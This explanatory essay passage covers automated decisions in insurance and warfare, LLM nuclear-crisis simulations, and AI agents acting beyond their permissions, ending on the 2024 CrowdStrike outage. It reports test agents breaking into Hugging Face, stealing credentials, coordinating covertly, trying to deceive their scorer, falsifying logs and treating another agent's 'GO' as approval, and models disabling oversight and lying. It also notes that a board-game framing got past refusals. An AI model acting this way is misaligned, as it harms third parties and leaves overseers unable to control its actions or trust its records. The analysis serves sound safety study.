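None of these systems resembles a general AI. nH Predict is a statistical forecast, PxDx is little more than a list, and the Arkansas algorithm was a set of categories. A general AI would probably make fewer mistakes like those in Arkansas, since it could read a patient's whole record and notice that someone with cerebral palsy had lost nearly half of her care for no medical reason. It could also write appeals in minutes. If every patient used one to contest each doubtful refusal, appeal rates might rise from 12 per cent towards 100, and insurers would lose most of what they gain from refusing too much.

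The insurer would also have a general AI, which could write a detailed and plausible justification for each refusal. Such a justification would be harder to contest than a form letter. A system rewarded for savings might learn that refusals save the most money when the patient does not appeal. It could then refuse old, isolated or very ill people more often, without being told to and without using age or illness as an explicit reason. No evidence shows that an insurer's software does this today, but the incentive already exists, and a more capable system would be better at finding this strategy.

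Shared software would also take away patients' chance to get an independent judgment elsewhere. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Humana, UnitedHealth's main rival in private Medicare, has also used nH Predict and faces a similar lawsuit. A patient who switched from one insurer to the other could therefore have received the same forecast. If the insurer, the hospital and the pharmacy all used one general AI, the doctor's second opinion might come from the same system as the first.

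## What happens when military decisions are left to AI?

Military decisions leave far less time for correction than insurance claims do. Armed forces use automation in three main ways. Some defensive weapons fire by themselves unless a person stops them. Targeting software proposes people or buildings to attack, and an officer approves each strike. Advisory software helps staff and leaders compare options in a crisis but does not control weapons. Only the defensive weapons make autonomous decisions in the strict sense.

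### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot batteries shoot down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, the operator must approve each engagement (in the loop), while in automatic mode the operator only supervises and can intervene (on the loop). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on the author's more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. An engineer told Hawley that the firing rules for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriots work much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode.

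In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because people could not manage each interception of an Iraqi Scud missile in time. The good results made the Army confident in the system. It then relied more on the software, gave operators less training and staffed crews with less experienced people, which left them less able to question the software.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. The battery's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to FlightGlobal, British investigators suspected a power failure in the equipment that identifies an aircraft as friendly, although it had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working. They also blamed the Patriot's classification criteria, firing rules and crew training. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet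 Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures.

Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person could check before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference created a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, where a ready launcher could fire without further approval, and the first available one did. Its interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

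The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them at areas the Patriots were defending.

The Patriots had otherwise done well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged that they had stopped eight of the nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and probably the ninth. Two of their eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft, during a period when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

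With so many friendly flights, the software could cause this result even if it rarely made mistakes. Suppose it mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 20,000 sorties and never misses a real missile. Over 41,000 sorties it would raise about two false alarms and nine true ones, so 18 per cent of its alarms would be false. If Iraq had fired only one missile, two of the three alarms would have been false, and on a day with no enemy missiles, every alarm is false however accurate the software is.

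A crew might still be right to act on a doubtful alarm. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the flight times of two Iraqi missiles at three to four minutes and six to seven minutes. They also compare the possible losses: thousands of deaths if a crew lets a missile through, and fewer than ten if it shoots down a friendly aircraft. Take 1,000 deaths and ten deaths, and let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real. Firing costs fewer lives on average when

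*p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 10*

which is true whenever *p* is above about 1 per cent. If the missile would kill only 20 people, *p* has to be above 33 per cent. A battery's designers therefore cannot choose a sensible threshold without knowing what the enemy is likely to fire and how many friendly aircraft will be nearby.

People also misidentify aircraft. In 1994 US fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. A general AI might do better than either the pilots or the Patriot because it could consider the wider situation. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. The Patriot's software could not make that inference. A more capable system probably could, if it were connected to the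 right information. The Defense Science Board found that air-defence systems shared data so poorly that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

### Lavender and the 20-second check

Targeting software proposes an attack but leaves the decision to an officer, so its effect depends on how carefully the officer checks each proposal. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The investigation relied on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

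According to +972 Magazine, the officers said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". According to an extract published by Longreads (2024), this officer would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to check that the target was male.

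At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the system were wrong about 5 per cent of them, the list would include 1,850 people who were not militants. Checking that a target is male would remove any women from that group, but no male civilians. As with Cigna's batches of refused claims, a person approved each decision without time to examine the evidence.

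A wrong name could lead to the deaths of a whole household because of what happened after a person was marked. The Conversation describes two related systems from +972's reporting. Habsora proposed buildings to bomb, and "Where's Daddy?" alerted the army when a marked person returned home, often to their family.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify people as militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Neither account is easy to confirm, because the officers were anonymous and the army has an interest in defending its conduct. The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, since an army can require independent verification while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on it.

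The United States also uses targeting software. Its best-known system, Maven, uses AI to analyze images and other intelligence and help staff find possible targets, and people approve the strikes. For both Maven and Lavender, the time people spend reviewing each strike and how often they reject one are better evidence of human control than the formal rule that a person must approve it.

A general AI would probably make fewer crude identification errors than a system like Lavender, but it could write a persuasive case for every target it chose, just as it could for every insurance claim it refused.

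### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders in a crisis make far fewer decisions than a targeting unit, but each of their decisions can affect a whole country. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He added that strategists already use such models for advice and will use them more.

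For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put five language models, including GPT-4, in charge of imaginary countries to test what their military advice might look like. The models could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose extreme violence or a nuclear strike.

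*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China. It reports that the experts and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or only to list actions. The study used models that are now far out of date.

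In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear power in a crisis over territory. Every pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population.

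| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's 14 games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| At least the level of a limited nuclear strike | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| At least a threat against major cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne's paper gives a figure of 95 per cent for both nuclear threats and nuclear use, but it counts every action at or above a limited strike as use. That includes threatening cities and issuing a final warning, neither of which involves an explosion. Payne notes that such threats came before any actual nuclear use three times. Headlines such as Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) gave the impression that the models launched nuclear weapons at almost every opportunity, while King's College London's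 *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the percentage for threats.

The 95 per cent figure also describes whole games, so it reflects their length as well as the models' tendency to escalate. The two sides made about 31 decisions per game on average. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 per cent of games would include at least one. In fact, actions at that level or above made up no more than about 11 per cent of any model's choices, though a single strike would still be a catastrophe.

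All-out war occurred in three games, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear levels, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. The rule never made an action milder, although a real accident might also delay or prevent an attack.

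The scoring also rewarded escalation, since the side that chose the more severe action usually gained territory. In one scenario, the instructions said that whoever hesitated would face "total annihilation", so a model that then struck first was following a strong hint. The scoring may help explain why no model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing.

Payne's most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 escalated far more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against other models and reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in only one of six games overall. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six of them. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause. Even so, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have thought it far more restrained than it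 was.

### Would the results hold outside the game?

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used separate questions instead of a continuing game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers placed real countries in them. Eight models each answered 9,514 versions of the questions five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

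In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose an actual strike most often, 1.9 per cent of the time, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all. Jensen and colleagues' results look much milder than Payne's, partly because they are percentages of decisions, while Payne's are percentages of games. If a model had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of choosing a strike at each decision, it would choose at least one strike in about 45 per cent of crises with 31 decisions.

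Consistency was a bigger problem. When Jensen and colleagues put the same escalation question to a model five times, with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. A leader who consulted the model once would not know whether asking again would produce different advice. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that this is not necessarily bias, because different countries may have good reasons to act differently.

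The language a model reasons in can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a game where only one country had nuclear weapons and launching them guaranteed victory. The instructions did not mention civilians. In a version where that country was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent kept the English prompt but told the model to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37 per cent of runs, compared with 93 per cent when told to reason in English. Five other models launched in most runs in either language.

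Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so Touchent had described the decision as a move in a board game. Military staff often phrase such questions as exercises anyway, so these refusals offer limited protection if that phrasing is enough to avoid them.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that these experiments are not really war games, which exist to study human judgement. Their objection is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what human leaders would do, but it matters less for studying how an AI adviser would behave.

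Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. Models learn from the public statements. Novels and films about nuclear war may also have an influence, but these experiments did not isolate it. If the training text is the main cause, developers could reduce the problem by adding more material on how to end a crisis or accept a defeat.

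It is unclear whether people would have escalated less in the same games, because Payne had no human players to compare with the models. No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but leaders, unlike players, face real consequences. Panda and Reddie mention anecdotal evidence that people in war games also seem more willing to use nuclear weapons than real leaders are. Zhao, a scholar at Princeton, suggested to Common Dreams that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. If so, a model might behave in a real crisis much as it does in a game, whereas a person would probably become more careful.

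### How long does a leader have?

Time pressure matters most when a leader must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons before incoming missiles destroy them. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, but one launched from a submarine close to the coast can arrive much sooner. The table uses 12 minutes as an example of a short flight and invented times for the steps before and after the decision.

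| | 30-minute flight | 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch and staff check it | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Officers assemble and brief the leader | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| The order reaches the crews and they launch | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| **Time left for the leader to decide** | **12 minutes** | **None (6 minutes short)** |

If AI did the checking and prepared the briefing in three minutes instead of 13, the leader would have 22 minutes in one case and four in the other. Automation can give a person more time to think, but the leader would be relying on a summary that nobody else had time to examine. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A state could keep that promise and still have AI prepare everything the leader sees before deciding.

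A country can also avoid the deadline by keeping enough weapons where they would survive an attack, such as on submarines. Its leader can then wait to see whether anything explodes.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not detected any. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war.

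The arithmetic used for the Patriot's false alarms also justifies his doubts. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given night is one in a million, and the sensors would always detect an attack.

| Source of the warning | Chance of a false alarm each night | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites alone | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Satellites with better software | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
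| Satellites and radar with independent errors, each wrong on 1 night in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| Satellites and radar, where radar repeats half of the satellites' errors | 1 in 2,000 | 0.2% |

In a severe crisis, the initial probability of an attack would be higher, and so would all the percentages in the last column. Independent sensors would still do better than a single improved one.

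A program that launched missiles on the satellite warning alone would have started a war in 1983. A simple rule requiring radar confirmation would have prevented this without any AI. A machine-learning system trained on earlier satellite images might have recognised the reflection, but only if its training data included similar reflections, and the satellites were new. A general AI could perhaps have taken into account, as Petrov did, that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

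The case for using AI in early warning is therefore reasonable. AI could quickly compare data from many sensors, recognise known sources of error and show the officer on duty why a warning is uncertain. The benefit would shrink if the same AI interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, because one flaw could then produce two matching mistakes, as in the table's last row.

Fewer false alarms could also make the remaining ones more dangerous. If a warning centre has a false alarm on one night in 1,000, that is about one every three years, so its staff learn to be suspicious of warnings. If the rate falls to one night in 10,000, it has one about every 27 years. With the table's figures, 99 per cent of warnings would still be false, but most officers would never have seen a false alarm.

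### When two automated forces meet

In 2003 two friendly forces briefly fought each other by mistake because each saw the other as a threat. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot battery locked onto a US F-16, according to SpaceNews. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and bombed its radar.

That exchange ended after one strike. Two automated forces could keep striking each other, even if their owners had told them only to match the other side's actions. Suppose countries A and B both have armed drones along their border. Each side's software measures the other's hostility on a numerical scale and responds at the same level, but its sensors overestimate hostility by 10 per cent.

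1. Wind blows one of A's drones across the border, an event with a true hostility of 1.
2. B's software measures 1.1 and moves its drones forward to match.
3. A's software measures B's response as 1.21 and matches that.
4. Each later response is 10 per cent stronger than the one before.

| Responses so far | Level | What the forces are doing | Time at 2 seconds per response | Time at 6 hours per response |
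|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1 | Jamming each other's signals | 16 seconds | 2 days |
| 15 | 4.2 | Shooting down drones | 30 seconds | Nearly 4 days |
| 19 | 6.1 | Bombing launch sites | 38 seconds | Nearly 5 days |

Human commanders with the same rule and the same faulty sensors would reach the same level of escalation, but they would have almost five days to telephone each other. The software's speed leaves people no time to stop the escalation, though it does not cause it.

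If country A's software responds at *a* times the level of B's last action, and B's at *b* times the level of A's, the conflict grows whenever *a × b* is more than 1. If A is cautious, it might set *a* at 0.9 and find in every test that its software calms the conflict. But if B's software has a *b* of 1.2, *a × b* is 1.08 and the conflict still grows. A's engineers cannot discover this by testing their own system, and B is unlikely to tell them its settings.

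Nobody has observed a spiral like this between two automated armies, but Payne's simulation gives some indirect support for the idea. After one side took an action at the nuclear levels, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. A general AI might detect a spiral and stop, as Claude did in one game against Gemini. But in a game against a copy of itself, Claude described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral", then escalated sharply on the grounds that backing down would encourage every other rival.

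## Could an AI take decisions that nobody gave it?

The two automated forces in the last example escalated under rules their owners had chosen. An AI agent might instead break its rules, for instance by using accounts, data or computers without permission. A cautious policy on delegating decisions would not prevent this, because no institution would have delegated the decision.

### Why more access helps with almost any goal

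Developers train agents by rewarding them for reaching goals. Most goals are easier to reach with more money or computing power, more time in operation, and access to more systems. Researchers call these instrumental goals because they are means to something else. For example, a company credit card would help both an agent that books travel and one that designs drugs. Bengio's argument about self-preservation is a special case of this.

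Suppose a system could bring about any of ten outcomes, and nine of them require it to keep running. If its goal is equally likely to be any of the ten, there is a 90 per cent chance that switching it off would prevent it from achieving that goal. The weak point is the assumption that all ten goals are equally likely, because developers choose goals on purpose and can reward a system for stopping when told to.

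The argument is easier to test if it includes costs. Let *p* be an agent's chance of completing a task with the access it has, *q* its chance with extra access, *R* the reward for success and *c* the average cost of breaking the rules, including any penalty. Extra access is worth taking when

*(q − p) × R > c*

If *R* is 100 points and extra access raises the chance of success from 95 to 97 per cent, the agent gains 2 points on average. If the task is impossible within the rules and extra access raises the chance from zero to 5 per cent, it gains 5. An average penalty of 3 points would deter the agent in the first case but not in the second. Agents are therefore likely to break rules most often when they can't succeed by following them.

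### A benefits office and its target

Goal misspecification occurs when people give a system a goal that only roughly matches what they want. Suppose a benefits office wants eligible people to get their money quickly, so it tells an AI agent to close as many claims as possible within ten days. An agent that follows the spirit of the instruction closes 600 of 1,000 new claims in time. The other 400 take longer because the claimants still have to send a document, such as a payslip.

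Another agent gives those 400 people three days to reply and closes a claim as abandoned if the claimant misses the deadline. If 150 reply and 250 don't, it closes all 1,000 claims in time, and its score rises from 60 to 100 per cent. If 70 per cent of the 250 were eligible, 175 people lose money they were due.

If the office counted abandoned claims as failures, the agent might refuse every incomplete claim, because a refusal is a decision. Deducting points for wrongful refusals would help only when the office found out about them. If the agent could change claims' recorded arrival dates, it could meet the target without deciding anything faster. A poorly chosen goal would then give it a reason to seek access to the office's records.

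Something similar happens in experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites one in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the measure used to train it is sound. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

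### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI system can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

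Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of the computing units that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data, as well as passwords and other credentials for the company's live systems, OpenAI reported in its technical account. About 95 per cent of the agents used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

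The pattern fits the prediction about impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Motive may not explain all of that difference, because stuck agents work for longer and have more time to find a message board.

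Agents also collected things they had no immediate use for. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and looked for access, information and credentials that might help the group. METR used AI tools to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
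|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score them, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but they are relevant to how its account differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI described the attack mainly as an attempt to look up answers, while METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

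Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got it, so they kept looking for a way to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI had wanted to measure skill, but the agents were acting on a mistaken belief about what they needed to do to pass.

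The evidence for self-preservation is much weaker. Some agents ended their runs, or risked failing their tasks, so that others could learn from the result. One worked out that its score was probably already lost and concluded "Sacrifice rational." These cases count against the idea that any capable agent will try to keep itself running, but they don't refute the theory, which predicts that a system will do so only when that serves its goal.

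### Did the agents know they were out of bounds?

In an early report, Fortune (2026) said that the models "may not have even considered the work 'cheating'". It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do. METR later read the agents' reasoning and found strong evidence that they often recognised the attack as unintended. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Carreira and METR could both be right, because an agent can know that it lacks permission without wanting to cause damage.

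A few agents refused to take part in the attack. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it should not have had. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would be manipulation. But these objections rarely stopped the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in.

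In one episode, an AI agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although no person had approved the action and the second agent had no authority to pass on. In a bank where agents send each other payment instructions, a similar exchange could look like a proper approval in the records.

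Those records might also be unreliable. At least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied showed interest in tampering with the logs of their own actions, and about 7 per cent falsified some entries. The falsifications METR found were small tests, and the agents wrote that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer. METR saw no sign that they were trying to hide from people, but a false entry still misleads anyone who relies on it.

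METR's findings have limits. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which covered 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. Three people had six days at OpenAI's offices, too little time to read all the material, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that the model had been deceptive.

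### How long did it take to notice?

OpenAI had several warnings. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. It revoked their credentials and tightened access, and testing resumed two days later. The leaders handling the incident did not know how significant the messages between agents were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on this failure to act.

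Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It found out because agents later attacked OpenAI's network, which set off an alert on 19 July. The next day, investigators matched stolen credentials with ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. Most of the agents on the message board had stopped running early on 12 July, possibly because some outside process ended them. METR could not establish why they stopped, so luck may have helped limit the attack.

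OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search the records of its own security tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The tests took place in another company's environment, which should have had no connection to the internet. The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

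| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | From 11 July, at Hugging Face | From April, at three organisations |
| How the developer found out | A security alert about its own network, 19–20 July | A review of old test records, 23–24 July |
| Developer informed those affected | 20 July | 27 July |
| Developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July |
| Longest time from access to public disclosure | 10 days | Three to four months |

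Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* gives the dates for the Anthropic cases and adds that all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. Paganini's (2026) *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* reports that the models behaved differently from one another once there were signs that the targets were real. At least at first, then, these cases resemble a misdirected order more than a decision to break the rules, though that did not reduce the harm to the victims.

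Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A tester who checked 1,000 of them at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding none of the six.

Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face was therefore not an isolated case, but faking a result is usually far less serious than a break-in, and a count of incidents doesn't show how often they happen.

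### Is it just the way people test these systems?

Sceptics can point out that agents in ExploitGym were told to attack software, sometimes given impossible tasks and allowed to keep trying for days. OpenAI had also switched off many of the safeguards that its customers' agents have. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases more than 100-fold.

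Earlier laboratory evidence is open to the same objection. Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it, but the researchers had told the models to achieve their goal "at all costs". This behaviour may be stronger evidence that the models follow instructions than that they have goals of their own.

The best reply comes from OpenAI's timeline. On 8 May, two months before the break-in, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online files, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. Nobody had asked the agent to hack anything, but it tried to break into an internal service to get online, and failed. Offices often set impossible tasks by accident, and the benefits agent in the earlier example would face one whenever a claimant failed to send a payslip.

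Better safeguards make violations rarer, but how many remain also depends on the number of tasks the AI runs. If safeguards cut violations from one task in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a company that runs a million tasks a day would still have about ten violations a day.

Training may be part of the cause. OpenAI found that agents probed the limits of their environment increasingly often during one training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. If training is part of the cause, better training should help, as OpenAI hopes. But Bengio and colleagues report that penalising cheating reduces it without eliminating it, and can lead models to produce outputs that evade monitoring.

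Another objection is that these systems have no stable goals. The agents at Hugging Face abandoned their tasks, adopted each other's aims and got in each other's way, which is a good argument against the idea that today's models have secret plans lasting for years. But an aim that lasted about two days was enough to compromise a company. Instability can even make things worse, as it did when one agent dropped its objections after reading the word "GO".

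Safety tests can't yet settle the dispute. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 models on four safety tests and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The result was 0.10, below the average of about 0.25 for four random rankings. The tests covered three different kinds of risk, so a model could reasonably do well on one and badly on another. But an agent's first-place ranking on one test gives a buyer little reason to expect it to do well on the others. Li and colleagues also found that most tests focus more on outside attacks than on risks that arise within the agent.

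### The International AI Safety Report's judgement

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In February 2026, they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this, although some showed early signs of the abilities it would require. They treat the gradual handover of decisions to AI as a separate problem.

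Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and where institutions will deploy them.

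The July break-in came five months later and made part of that assessment out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not yet operate autonomously for long periods and that they lost track of their progress on longer tasks. At OpenAI, some agents ran for days, and one passed its notes to a successor that had more time left. But the agents still made many basic mistakes. Some crashed their own runs, and METR never saw them fool the scorer, which was their main aim.

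The central judgement still holds for these incidents. Hugging Face shut the agents out within about two days of the first breach. By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all work that used that family of research models, though it found one more version running on 29 July. The agents never controlled a market, a health service or an armed force. OpenAI nevertheless called the incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". That is a personal opinion, and the evidence does not show how many more warnings there will be.

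A general AI would be able to complete more tasks within the rules, which would raise *p* in the earlier inequality and give it less reason to break them. It would also be better at getting and using extra access, which would raise *q*. Generality could therefore make an AI more or less likely to break the rules, depending on whether people kept setting tasks at the limit of what the system could do.

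Bengio and colleagues say that the danger from a deployed system also depends on how critical its surroundings are, which channels it can use to affect the world, and what it has permission to do. A bank or hospital may not control all three. OpenAI had given its agents no permission to use the internet, but they reached another company's live systems anyway. An agent that starts with access to a payment account or patient records would need fewer steps to cause harm.

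## Could one failure reach all three fields at once?

If banks, hospitals and arms manufacturers all used general-purpose AI, a few developers might end up supplying all three fields. Those developers would probably rely on the same few cloud companies, which rent out the computers that AI models run on. A faulty new version of a model, or an outage at a cloud company, could disrupt a bank, a hospital and an air force on the same day.

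Suppose that each of the three relies on a supplier that fails on one day in 1,000.

| Arrangement | Chance that all three are in trouble on a given day |
|---|---|
| Three separate suppliers, no fallbacks | 1 in 1 billion |
| One shared supplier, no fallbacks | 1 in 1,000 |
| One shared supplier, and a separate fallback in each place that fails one time in ten | 1 in 1 million |
| One shared supplier, and one shared fallback that fails one time in ten | 1 in 10,000 |

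A joint failure is a million times as likely when the three fields share a supplier as when each has its own. Separate fallbacks remove much of this added risk, but they help less if they share a weakness, as two AI models do when they run in the same data centre.

Two failures in 2024 show what happens when many institutions depend on one company. Neither involved autonomous AI.

### A bad update on 8.5 million computers

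CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches a company's computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines. The update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices* (Gately, 2024). David Weston, a vice-president at Microsoft, said the effects were so broad because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services.

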